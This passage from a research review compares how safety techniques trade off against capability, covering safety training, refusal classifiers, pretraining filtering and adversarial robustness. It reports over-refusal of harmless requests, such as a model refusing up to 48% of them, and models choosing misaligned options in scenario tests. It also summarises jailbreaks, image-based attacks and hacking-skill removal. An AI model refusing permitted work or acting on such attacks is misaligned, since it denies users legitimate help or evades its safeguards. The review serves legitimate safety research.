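| With OGPSA | 87.8 | 55.0 | 80.0 | 47.9 |

On Qwen, the older remedies recovered about half of the lost capability but lost 11 to 15 points of safety, so they may only have traded safety for capability along the same frontier. OGPSA cut the capability loss from 5.1 points to 1.9 and lost only 0.6 points of safety, so it seems to lower the cost of safety training.

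The Llama result is harder to interpret. Average safety barely changed because a large gain on a test about stereotypes offset a drop from 59.4 to 45.8 on a test built from real user conversations. A developer who mainly wants the model to refuse harmful requests would have less safety than before, with a smaller loss in benchmark performance.

The paper's summary measure makes the improvement on Qwen look more general than it was. Sun, Zhang and colleagues report that OGPSA raised the "average gain" from 34.0% to 42.7%. This is the mean percentage change across the ten tests, so a test with a very low starting score, such as SimpleQA, can dominate it. On SimpleQA, which tests knowledge of obscure facts, the original model answered 3.33% of questions correctly, the ordinary safety-trained model 0.53%, and the OGPSA model 3.03%. The 2.5-point difference between the two safety-trained models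 accounts for 7.5 of the 8.8 points by which the average gain improved. On the knowledge test MMLU, the OGPSA model did slightly worse than the ordinary safety-trained one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues advise readers to look at the individual scores.

In one comparison, OGPSA lengthened training from 109 minutes to 176, so it lowers the performance tax but raises the development tax. It also protects only the skills that its general examples represent. With examples of helpful answers alone, Qwen scored 1.9% on SimpleQA after DPO. Adding examples about truthfulness raised the score to 3.4%.

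In the same experiments, the capability directions seem to move during ordinary safety training, at least for the skill SimpleQA tests, whereas Young's geometric theory treats them as fixed. When Sun, Zhang and colleagues computed the directions only once, the SimpleQA score was 1.5%, about the same as with no projection. They had to recompute the directions every few steps to get the benefit.

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, protect the model's internal calculations instead. Each part of a network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, *W*. Niu and colleagues run 1,000 general examples through the model and collect the inputs to that part as the columns of a matrix *K*. If safety training changes the weights by Δ, and Δ*K* = 0, then

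(*W* + Δ)*K* = *WK*,

so the part produces the same output as before on all of those examples. Their method, NSPO, forces each reinforcement learning update to satisfy this condition approximately. It can't do so exactly, because the general examples make at least slight use of almost every direction, and NSPO has to ignore the faintest ones.

On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, NSPO cut the average share of harmful requests that succeeded across seven tests from 10.7% to 3.2%, while average capability went from 58.9 to 59.1. Of the eight other methods compared, only W-DOOR came close on safety, at 3.8%, but it lost 16.4 points of capability. Some of that loss may come from settings that didn't suit this model. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, NSPO cut the rate from 7.7% to 3.1% and lost 0.6 points of capability. The next safest method reached 4.3% and lost 4.7 points.

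These are the clearest reductions in capability loss of the group, since on both models NSPO was at least as safe as the closest alternative and lost much less benchmark performance. However, using more general examples to build *K* preserved more capability but reduced safety, because it left less room for safety training to work. Niu and colleagues also tested the usual penalty for drifting from the original model. It protected capability but lost much of the safety gain, similar to the loss of reward in the InstructGPT experiments.

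*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses both forgetting and the order of training by using reinforcement learning to train reasoning models on safety and reasoning problems together. Mathematics and coding answers are checked automatically. For harmful requests, another language model scores whether the reasoning recognises the danger, whether anything harmful appears, whether the answer matches the reasoning, and whether the refusal offers something useful. The paper calls all of these rewards verifiable, although a language model's judgment is much easier to fool than a check of a numerical answer.

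SAVeR² also projects gradients, but only when the safety and reasoning gradients conflict, meaning that the angle between them is above 90 degrees. It doesn't change steps that would improve both safety and reasoning. This avoids the problem in Young's 60-degree example, where holding capability fixed made the model worse on both measures.

SAVeR² raised the average safety score of a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model from 44.0 to 92.8 and lowered its average capability score from 65.5 to 64.8. The strongest competing methods scored lower on both, at about 83 for safety and 62 for capability. SAVeR²'s capability loss was larger on LiveCodeBench, a coding test, where the score fell from 39.8 to 33.7. The version with these results also refused 48% of the harmless requests in three over-refusal tests, up from 5%. The capability average doesn't include those tests.

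Average capability rose by 1.5 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 0.5 points for the 14-billion-parameter model. The models had also practised mathematics and coding, so these gains don't show that safety training left capability unharmed. The right baseline is a model that received the same reasoning practice but no safety training. Sun, Liu and colleagues use that baseline to derive their projection rule, but their main results compare the finished model with the original one. In their tests of individual components, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 2.5 points lower on MATH500 and 1.2 points lower on LiveCodeBench without the projection, and was less safe on all three safety tests. The projection therefore seems to improve the trade-off between safety and capability, but how much safety training reduces capability overall remains unknown.

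Some methods avoid losing benchmark performance by using a lot of computation in training. In *QA-LIGN*, Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2025) reward a model according to a checklist of 167 questions about each answer. Each update uses 16 prompts with five answers each, which by their formula takes 13,360 calls to a judging model, or about 1.3 million over the whole run. The trained model scored 4.1 points higher than its baseline on school mathematics problems and gave far fewer harmful answers. But the baseline was a Llama model that someone had fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests, so the comparison doesn't show how much performance an ordinary model would lose by being made safer. A longer run of DPO matched QA-LIGN on mathematics and general safety tests. It also resisted a set of stronger attacks better, with 43% of them succeeding compared with 52% for QA-LIGN. QA-LIGN's clearest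 advantage was that it refused fewer harmless requests.

### When TruthfulQA counts as capability

As in *Flexible Realignment of Language Models*, counting TruthfulQA as a capability benchmark can make a safety method appear to leave capability intact. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, build on the finding that refusals often depend on a small set of neurons, the network's processing units, which an attacker who can edit the model can switch off. Their method, ABS-Align, gradually switches off those neurons during DPO training, so the model has to learn to refuse by other means, and then restores them. The resulting models resisted a wide range of attacks much better. On Llama-3-8B, for example, the average success rate of ten kinds of disguised harmful request fell from 48% to 18%.

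Dashtbani and Dmitrienko measured "utility" on five tests, one of which was TruthfulQA. The table gives the average change with and without it.

| Model | All five tests | Without TruthfulQA | TruthfulQA alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +0.7 | −1.4 | +9.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | +3.1 | +0.3 | +14.3 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +2.0 | −0.9 | +13.8 |
| Qwen-3-4B | +2.1 | −0.3 | +11.8 |

ABS-Align appears to improve capability as well as safety on all four models if TruthfulQA is counted as a capability benchmark. Without TruthfulQA, three of the four models lost a little capability. Many researchers use TruthfulQA as a safety test, and *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) places it among hallucination tests, under truthfulness rather than safety. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko's capability label is also defensible, since a truthful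 model is more useful and TruthfulQA scores tend to rise with general capability. But the improvement of 9 to 14 points is the same under either label, and counting it as capability offsets real losses in knowledge and common-sense reasoning.

The choice matters less for the other four tests, which aren't safety tests. ABS-Align probably lowers scores on those slightly. A comparison on Gemma-2-2B helps isolate the effect of switching neurons off. Ordinary DPO with the same data lowered the score on WinoGrande, a common-sense test, by 0.4 points, and the full method lowered it by 1.5. But the score of an attack that removes safety neurons fell from 0.52 to 0.23, where 0 means the attack got nothing harmful. The comparison didn't include TruthfulQA, so it doesn't show whether the truthfulness gain came from ABS-Align's new step or from the ordinary preference training around it.

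### Safety lost when models learn to reason

The trade-off also appears in reverse, when training a model to reason makes it less safe. In Huang and colleagues' experiment, the original Qwen model gave harmful answers to 16.7% of the harmful questions, while the three reasoning models made from it did so for 29.5%, 50.7% and 60.4%. The models that gained more on GPQA also gave more harmful answers, but this link is suggestive at best because there were only three models, trained on different data.

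Cho, Song and colleagues argue in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* that how much reasoning training damages safety depends on the training method. They compared models before and after two kinds of reasoning training. Supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions raised the average harmfulness score by 0.83 on a scale from 0 to 4. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers changed it by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero.

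Their theory explains why this could happen. This kind of reinforcement learning makes the model's successful ways of responding more likely, within a limit on how far the model may drift. Suppose a model has two equally common ways of responding, only one of which solves problems. If both are safe 90% of the time, shifting towards the successful one leaves average safety at 90%. If the successful one is safe 80% of the time and the other 100%, average safety starts at 90% and falls towards 80% during training. Average safety therefore stays the same when success and safety are unrelated. That is plausible for training on mathematics, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

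The experiment is weaker than its headline comparison suggests, because the models didn't gain the same amount of capability. These are the results for models made from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, with harmfulness measured on questions from the BeaverTails dataset.

| Model | Reasoning training | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 13.3 | 81.6 | 9.9% |
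| Cho and colleagues' model | Reinforcement learning | 16.7 | 82.2 | 15.7% |
| OpenThinker-32B | Supervised | 60.0 | 93.2 | 27.5% |
| s1.1-32B | Supervised | 53.3 | 91.6 | 50.3% |

The model trained with reinforcement learning solved one more of the 30 AIME problems, while the supervised models solved 12 to 14 more. A method that barely changes a model will usually preserve its safety, but harmful answers on this dataset still rose by almost 6 points. The table also shows that a larger gain in reasoning doesn't always come with a larger loss of safety. OpenThinker scores higher than s1.1 on both mathematics tests and gives about half as many harmful answers.

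Cho and colleagues do report some large gains from reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH500 rose from 63.6 to 80.2, and its harmful answers fell from 63% to 53%. But that model had not been through safety training and was already answering most of the harmful questions, so it had little safety to lose. They report no case of a well-protected model learning to reason much better through reinforcement learning alone.

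### From small open models to frontier systems

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 32 billion parameters and publicly downloadable weights. Such models are good for comparing methods, since researchers can start two runs from the same weights and change one thing. They are much less useful for estimating how much benchmark performance a leading developer would lose through safety training. Many of the starting models had already been through safety training, so the experiments measure the effect of adding more. The added training is also narrow, often a few thousand examples, whereas a large developer can mix safety data with everything else it wants the model to learn.

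It is also unclear how the performance loss from safety training changes with model size. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2022 that RLHF lowered the scores of small models and raised those of large ones. Sun, Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern over a narrower range of sizes. Supervised safety training lowered the scores of Qwen2.5 models with 0.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters by 5.4, 3.3 and 7.0 points, respectively, on a test of following instructions.

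Developers could settle much of this because they have their models from before and after each stage of training, but they usually publish scores only for the version they release. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) was an early exception. It gave an average of 73.7% on a set of exams before RLHF and 74.0% after it, which suggests that RLHF had a negligible effect on exam performance, although it covered much more than safety.

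DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) that its reasoning model R1 scored 63.7% on a Chinese test of factual knowledge and would have scored above 70% without safety training. The company attributed the loss to refusals, so the model may still have known the answers. In that case, methods that prevent forgetting would not have helped.

Sun, Liu and colleagues later applied SAVeR² to R1 itself, which has 671 billion parameters and is the largest model in any of these experiments. Its reasoning correctly identified the risk in 73% of harmful requests, up from 38%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6 to 85.3. That loss looks small, but MMLU was the only capability test they reported for R1, and it barely tests mathematics and coding, where the smaller models lost the most.

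## What filters, refusals and removed training data cost

A safety technique can make a model less useful without lowering its benchmark scores. SAVeR², for example, barely changed a 7-billion-parameter model's average capability score but made it refuse far more harmless requests. Filters around a model leave its knowledge and reasoning intact, but they add computation to every conversation and sometimes block legitimate ones. When dangerous material is removed from training data, some of the capability loss is deliberate, and a benchmark average can't separate it from unintended damage.

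### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is when a model refuses a harmless request because it looks harmful. For example, a model may refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program, because the request contains the word "kill". Ordinary capability benchmarks almost never contain such questions. Algebra problems don't look dangerous, so a model that refuses far too much can still solve them. If its algebra score falls after safety training, forgetting is a more likely cause than refusal. Measuring over-refusal therefore requires harmless questions that look dangerous.

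In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (August 2026), Yoon, Park and Ritter used three sets of such questions to compare how much safety training reduces helpfulness in different languages. They took 100 questions from each set and translated them into Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, which made 1,800 with the English originals. Four open models answered them, both as released and with the internal direction most closely tied to refusal removed. The altered copies stood in for models without safety training. GPT-5-mini then judged which of the two versions' answers was more helpful.

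The safety cost is the percentage of comparisons that the copy without refusals wins, so 50% means that the two versions are equally helpful.

| Model | Cost in English | Average cost in the other five languages | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 17.5 | 36.8 | +19.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 28.4 | 39.3 | +10.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.1 | 50.7 | +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 57.4 | 47.1 | −10.3 |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that people who don't use English consistently give up more for safety. That is clearly true of two of the four models. Even for those two, the released version won most comparisons in every language, so speakers of other languages still benefited from it, but less. It won partly because removing the refusal direction does some damage of its own, lowering Gemma's score on ordinary multilingual tasks by 2.5 points in English and 4.8 in Chinese. The results therefore probably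 underestimate how much people give up in absolute terms, and the differences between languages are more trustworthy.

Those differences were much smaller when the same models answered 300 everyday requests, falling from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma and from 10.9 to −0.1 for Qwen2.5. An evaluation that used only plainly harmless questions would have missed most of the effect. Answer length also explains some of the original differences, which shrink to 13.3 points for Gemma and 8.0 for Qwen2.5 among pairs of answers of similar length.

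Counting refusals would also have missed a lot, because a model can answer a request and still leave out useful information. On the hardest of the three sets, refusals account for most of the cost. On the other two, the released models in most cases refused only slightly more often than their copies, yet the cost varied between languages. When both versions answered, the judge most often preferred one because its information was more usable or more complete.

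Qwen3's lower cost outside English is harder to explain. Yoon and colleagues attribute it to safety behaviour that is not triggered in other languages, but their safety figures support this only weakly. The released Qwen3 gave unsafe answers to 6.7% of harmful requests in both English and Thai, and 7.0% in Arabic. The rate was much higher only in Korean, at 10.2%.

They also ran a smaller experiment with a better baseline. They trained two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on the same 60,000 multilingual examples, then added 20,000 ordinary examples for one copy and 20,000 English safety examples for the other. Both copies had the same amount of training, so the comparison doesn't depend on removing anything from a finished model. The copy without safety data won 57.9% of comparisons in English and 41.6% in four other languages. Safety training made this model less helpful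 in English, where the loss was greatest. This matches the result for the larger Qwen3 but contradicts the headline finding, so which users lose more helpfulness seems to depend on the model and its training data.

### Anthropic's classifiers as a test of cheaper safety

Here, a classifier is a program that reads a conversation and blocks it if it looks dangerous. Anthropic built its Constitutional Classifiers to stop universal jailbreaks on questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A universal jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards on most questions in a dangerous field.

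According to Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a prototype withstood thousands of hours of human attempts to break it, but it refused many harmless requests and needed a lot of computation. An updated version greatly reduced both problems. The accompanying paper, *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025), reports that the update added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model and raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations out of 5,000 real ones. Anthropic's evidence that the update protected as well as the prototype came from synthetic tests. Quoting the prototype's record against human attackers alongside the update's computation and refusal figures would therefore combine results from two different systems.

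*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successor to a system that had one classifier for the user's input and another that checked only the model's output. The new system checks the output together with the input. It also relies on a linear probe, a simple formula that converts numbers the protected model has already computed into a danger score. For a model with 27 billion parameters, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per piece of text, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

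The probe screens every conversation and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. One unit of compute here is the amount the larger classifier uses on one conversation. An intermediate design screened all traffic with a classifier that used about a third as much compute and passed on roughly 10%, for an average of 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units per conversation. The probe uses almost no compute and passes on 5.5%, for an average of about 0.055 units. That is about an eighth as much, which agrees with the saving that Cunningham and colleagues report.

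The comparison covered four systems, including a rebuilt version of the predecessor. An attack counted as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computation (predecessor = 100) | Conversations refused | Serious vulnerabilities found | Per million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
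| Rebuilt predecessor | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 18.7 |
| One classifier for input and output | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 8.8 |
| Two classifiers in stages | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 8.8 |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 5.1 |

Anthropic reports that the final system adds about 1% to computation, down from 23.7%. Not all of this reduction came from new safety ideas, because newer models and better engineering had already cut the larger classifier's computation to a third before the staged design reduced it further.

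In a like-for-like comparison, the refusal rate fell by about a third, from 0.073% for the rebuilt predecessor to 0.05%. The reduction is 87% only when measured against the 0.38% from 2025. The final system also refuses more than the two-classifier design, so that last step trades more refusals for less computation.

Protection seems to have improved, but the figure for the final system rests on a single vulnerability. If that system were as weak as the predecessor, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with a 12% chance of one or none. The three newer designs, which all read output in context, together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. This is less than half the predecessor's rate, so a large loss of protection is unlikely.

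The tests also used different guarded models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the predecessor and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for the final system, and Anthropic changed the questions and prizes along the way. Cunningham and colleagues expect the choice of guarded model to matter little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. A rate per attempt is also a weak guide to what determined experts can do. Paid testers found no universal jailbreak for the two-classifier design, but experts outside that programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

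A stricter comparison fixes the refusal rate and runs every system against the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues did this with about 7,000 recorded exchanges, setting each classifier to refuse 0.1% of a public collection of ordinary conversations. The probe and classifier together stopped more attacks than the classifier alone and used about a hundredth of the computation. Recorded attacks can't adapt to a new defence, so this comparison can only supplement the live tests.

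For a developer satisfied with the predecessor's protection, the successor lowers cost by reducing both computation and refusals. It may also raise the safety ceiling, but Anthropic could have made the old classifiers stricter and accepted more refusals, and nobody has compared the new system with that alternative.

The average refusal rate doesn't show which users are refused most. A rate of 0.05% is one conversation in 2,000, but a filter for weapons-related science will mostly block people who ask about science. If 1% of conversations concerned the relevant parts of biology and chemistry, and all the refusals fell there, the system would refuse 5% of those conversations. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

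### Filtering dangerous text before training

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without its safety classifiers, so developers of open models have more reason to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model in the first place.

Judging such an attempt takes two measurements on a pair of models trained in the same way, one on all the data and one on the filtered data:

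- intended loss = dangerous-skill score with all the data − dangerous-skill score with filtered data
- collateral loss = useful-skill score with all the data − useful-skill score with filtered data

A good filter makes the first large and the second small. Adding the two together would penalise a filter for working.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text related to biological threats. The filtering took less than 1% of the total training computation. The resulting models knew much less of the targeted material, and they resisted relearning it during further training on up to 300 million tokens (short pieces of text). The researchers saw no loss in unrelated skills, but losses are most likely in related ones, because a filter for biological threats will tend to catch useful text about microbiology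 and medicine. The models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt.

Anthropic ran a similar experiment on text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* that accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, with no significant loss on ordinary tasks. Guessing would score 25%, so filtering removed 2.9 of the unfiltered model's 8.7 points above chance, which they describe as a 33% reduction. The unfiltered model knew too little about the subject to lose much, so the experiment doesn't show how much dangerous or useful knowledge a far more capable model would lose.

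*Alignment Pretraining* (January 2026) tested whether models behave worse because their training data contains so much about AI systems behaving badly. The researchers used the *Deep Ignorance* project's unfiltered model as a baseline and trained three more of the same size. For one, they filtered out most discussion of AI. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which showed AI systems behaving badly in one case and well in the other. They gave each model short scenarios with one aligned and one misaligned option. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned one.

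| Training data | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Scenarios not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing text, and it also worked on scenarios that the documents didn't cover. The effect lasted through later fine-tuning. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the fine-tuned baseline chose the misaligned option 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. These are choices between two written options, and a model that picks the right one may still act differently on a real task.

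Any capability loss here is unintended. *Alignment Pretraining* reports an average loss of at most 4 points across seven capability benchmarks and calls it minimal. That understates the worst case, because a 4-point loss is not much smaller than the loss from ordinary safety training in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' Qwen experiment, although the models and tests were different. The development tax can be modest, because adding the documents during only the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit.

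Filtering was less precise. It flagged 9.3% of the pretraining text, including material about fictional robots, and the researchers replaced the flagged text by repeating other documents. A developer would give up a good deal of ordinary text for a smaller improvement in behaviour.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI used data removal on a model close to the frontier. The company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as its earlier Kimi K3 with much more post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company noticed hacking ability rising steadily as it increased post-training. It traced the rise to security material in its general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, it removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

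Moonshot then tested models in-house on exploiting real software flaws, with three attempts at each task. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks, compared with 81.0% for the released version. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports a score of 33.3% for K3.

The 9.5-point difference is the intended loss and a fair measure of what the removal achieved. The released model is still 47.7 points better at hacking than K3. Without the removal, the new training would have added 57.2 points, so the removal took back about a sixth of the gain. The technique worked, but the released model is more dangerous than its predecessor. A developer that reported only the 9.5-point reduction would make the release look like a safety advance, and a critic who looked only at the 47.7-point increase would wrongly conclude that the removal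 had done nothing.

Even the 9.5 points may overstate the obstacle to an attacker. If every task had the same chance of success on every attempt, 81.0% after three attempts would mean about 43% per attempt, against 54% for the version without the removal. An attacker could then match that version's three-attempt success rate with four or five attempts. If the removal instead made some tasks impossible, more attempts at those tasks wouldn't help, and the removal would be a bigger obstacle than it looks.

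The collateral loss is harder to find. Moonshot AI reports that K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% on an internal test of long coding projects, up from 55.95% for K3. That gain doesn't show that the removal was harmless, because K3.1 Pro also had far more training. The right comparison is with the same 90.5% version, whose coding score might have been even higher. The intended and collateral losses also overlap in this field. People who defend software look for the same flaws as people who attack it, so some of the intended loss also falls on defenders. Maier notes that Moonshot itself justifies open access partly by saying that it helps defenders.

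The reduction was probably small because Moonshot kept the general coding training, and finding a flaw in a program takes much the same understanding as repairing one. Moonshot also removed the material only from later training, so K3 kept whatever it had learned in its original pretraining. The *Deep Ignorance* models, by contrast, were never trained on most of the targeted text, and knowledge of biological threats is easier to separate from a model's other abilities.

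Refusals were unlikely to cover the remaining risk. NIST, the US standards agency, tested the older K3 and found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits or carry out offensive operations. Anyone who downloads an open model can also remove its safeguards.

Moonshot's stated aim was to avoid pushing the limits of hacking ability with an open model, which is more limited than making K3.1 Pro safe. It says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. On Moonshot's own test, the removal also kept K3.1 Pro below DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7%. But *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that K3.1 Pro matched Anthropic's system from June 2026 on three new simulated networks. It was the first open-weight model to do so. This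 is consistent with Moonshot's claim to be a few months behind the best closed models, but it means the removal did not stop K3.1 Pro from raising the level of hacking ability that anyone can download.

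## How to tell whether the highest attainable safety has risen

Anthropic's newer classifiers made existing protection much cheaper, but it is still unclear whether they raised the safety ceiling. It is generally harder to show that the ceiling has risen than that cost has fallen. A developer can show that cost has fallen by comparing the costs of two systems that fail equally often. To show that the ceiling has risen, the developer also needs to know the lowest failure rate the old techniques could have reached with any amount of effort, which a single before-and-after result doesn't show.

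### Why safety curves level off

Suppose a developer doubles the effort spent on a technique, then doubles it again, and sees the failure rate fall from 10% to 6% to 4%. At least two simple formulas fit these results well.

| Effort | 2 + 8/effort | 10 × effort^(−0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 6% | 6.3% |
| 4 | 4% | 4.0% |
| 16 | 2.5% | 1.6% |
| 1,024 | 2.0% | 0.1% |

The first formula sets a floor of 2% on the failure rate, however much effort the developer applies, and the second has no floor. The developer can't tell which is right without applying far more effort or finding an independent reason to expect a floor.

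Even when a curve clearly levels off, the reason may be that the test is saturated, meaning it can no longer register improvements. With 200 test cases, a system that fails 1% of the time has a 13% chance of passing them all, and a system that fails 0.1% of the time has an 82% chance. If both pass, the test can't separate them, although one fails ten times as often. A test can also saturate below a perfect score if some of its answer key is wrong. A larger or corrected test would show progress again.

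A plateau may also mean that one method has reached its limit while others could go further. A filter that reads each message separately will miss an attack spread over several messages, however much training data it gets. The safety ceiling is the highest level that any known technique or combination of techniques can reach. A plateau is therefore good evidence of a ceiling only if the test could still register improvement and quite different methods, alone and together, stall at about the same level.

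### The estimated limit for image classifiers

The most thorough attempt to draw such a curve concerns image classifiers, programs that name the object in a picture. An attacker can make a classifier give the wrong answer by changing a picture so slightly that people barely notice. Researchers often study this with CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. In the standard setup, the attacker can change each colour value of each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that the classifier names correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still names correctly after AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, has altered them.

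The main defence is adversarial training. For each training picture *x* with the correct label *y*, an attack searches for the permitted change δ that most increases the classifier's error *L*. Training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce that error:

minimise over θ the average of max over δ of *L*(*f*_θ(*x* + δ), *y*).

The search makes each training step about nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

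Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, carried out hundreds of training runs. They varied the number of weights *N*, the number of training pictures *D*, and the quality of those pictures, which came from image generators. Then they fitted the formula

*L* = *c*₁/*N*^*p* + *c*₂/*D*^*q* + *E*.

The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. *E* is the error that would remain if both were infinitely large. The formula predicts that robust accuracy levels off at about 90% if the generated pictures are perfect.

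| | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Best ordinary classifier | 99.5% | |
| Best earlier robust classifier | | 71.1% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues' best classifier | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| Most robust classifier in a 2026 comparison | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Predicted limit of adversarial training | | about 90% |
| Estimated human accuracy on the attacked pictures | | 90.5% |

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured how much clean accuracy robust classifiers give up. Across 98 robust classifiers, clean accuracy averaged 12.0 points below that of the best ordinary classifier and 7.6 points below that of an ordinary classifier with the same or a similar design. The ten most robust were only 5.9 points below the best ordinary classifier. Better methods have therefore made classifiers more robust while reducing the loss of clean accuracy, which fits a falling cost but doesn't show whether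 the limit has moved.

Bartoldson and colleagues' results separate the two more clearly. By choosing better combinations of network size and dataset size, they matched the previous best method's robustness with 20% less training computation, which is a cost reduction. Their record of 73.7% came from using a larger network and more data, so it is a higher point on the same curve. Neither result changes *E*. Replacing one of their best real generators of training pictures with a hypothetical perfect one lowers the estimated *E* from 0.56 to 0.48, so better generators would raise the predicted ceiling even if nobody used them to train a record-breaking classifier for years.

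Much of the evidence for the predicted plateau comes from choosing a formula that allows one. Bartoldson and colleagues also tried a simpler fit, a power law with no *E* term. For the same real generator, it predicts an error of 0.50 with 10²⁵ training operations, below the minimum of 0.56 predicted by the formula with a plateau. That is about 40,000 times as many operations as in the largest run behind these fits, which used roughly 2.5 × 10²⁰. The formula with a plateau still has more support, since it correctly predicted results for picture generators that they had left out of the fit.

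The researchers therefore looked for an independent reason to expect a limit. Three members of the team examined the 2,629 pictures, out of 10,000, that had fooled their best classifier. On average, they named about 64% of these correctly. Assuming they would have named all the other pictures correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.5%, close to the predicted plateau. In 727 cases, the attack seemed to have changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. Some of these pictures were unclear, but for 39% of them, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the classifier.

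Much of the gap between 90% and 100% therefore seems to be a fault in the test. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 pictures, estimated human accuracy rose to 96.5% and their classifier's to 79.5%, although the classifier hadn't changed. The agreement between people and the formula is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because the attack targeted the classifier rather than the people, and it would have produced different pictures for a different classifier.

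The gap between 74% and 90% is mostly due to cost. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human accuracy with current methods would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading chips of the time. A developer would run out of money long before reaching the 90% ceiling, and so would never observe it.

### A plateau that belonged to one method

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025), a later study co-written by Bartoldson, examined a plateau in a different defence, which is to have the model use more computation to reason before it answers. Earlier experiments had found that this helps some language models resist written attacks, with the success rate of several kinds of attack falling towards zero. But when attacks were hidden in images, their success rate against a version of OpenAI's o1 that can read images fell only from 46%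 to 39% at the largest amount of reasoning shown.

That curve alone doesn't establish that about 39% was the best attainable. McDonald and colleagues suspected that the model couldn't use its reasoning because the attack had already corrupted its reading of the image. They gave some adversarial training to the image-processing part of an open reasoning model that had gained little from extra computation. Extra reasoning then improved the model's resistance significantly.

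They found a similar pattern when they instructed models to ignore text inside an image. The attacker tried to make the model produce a particular insult, and the attacker's loss is higher when the model is less likely to produce it. In the model with the most adversarial training, the loss after 300 steps of attack was 12.4 without the instruction and 21.1 with it. In a model with no adversarial training, the attack succeeded despite the instruction. Each figure is an average of only two runs, but the difference is large.

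The 39% limit was therefore probably a limit of reasoning without adversarial training, and combining the two defences can get past it. An evaluator who tested each defence alone would have underestimated the ceiling.

### The cost of a fixed target as models grow

Bartoldson and colleagues chose how much to spend and measured the resulting robustness. Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, published in October, does the reverse. Canale chooses a safety target, such as a 10% failure rate, and measures the effort needed to reach it with a given method. For a model of size *N*, Canale models this burden as

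*B* = *aN*^α.

Each risk has its own exponent α. Suppose the safety budget grows in proportion to the model. If α is below 1, the burden takes a shrinking share of the budget, which Canale calls "scaling helps". If α is about 1, the share stays the same. If α is above 1, the share grows, and the developer accumulates "alignment debt".

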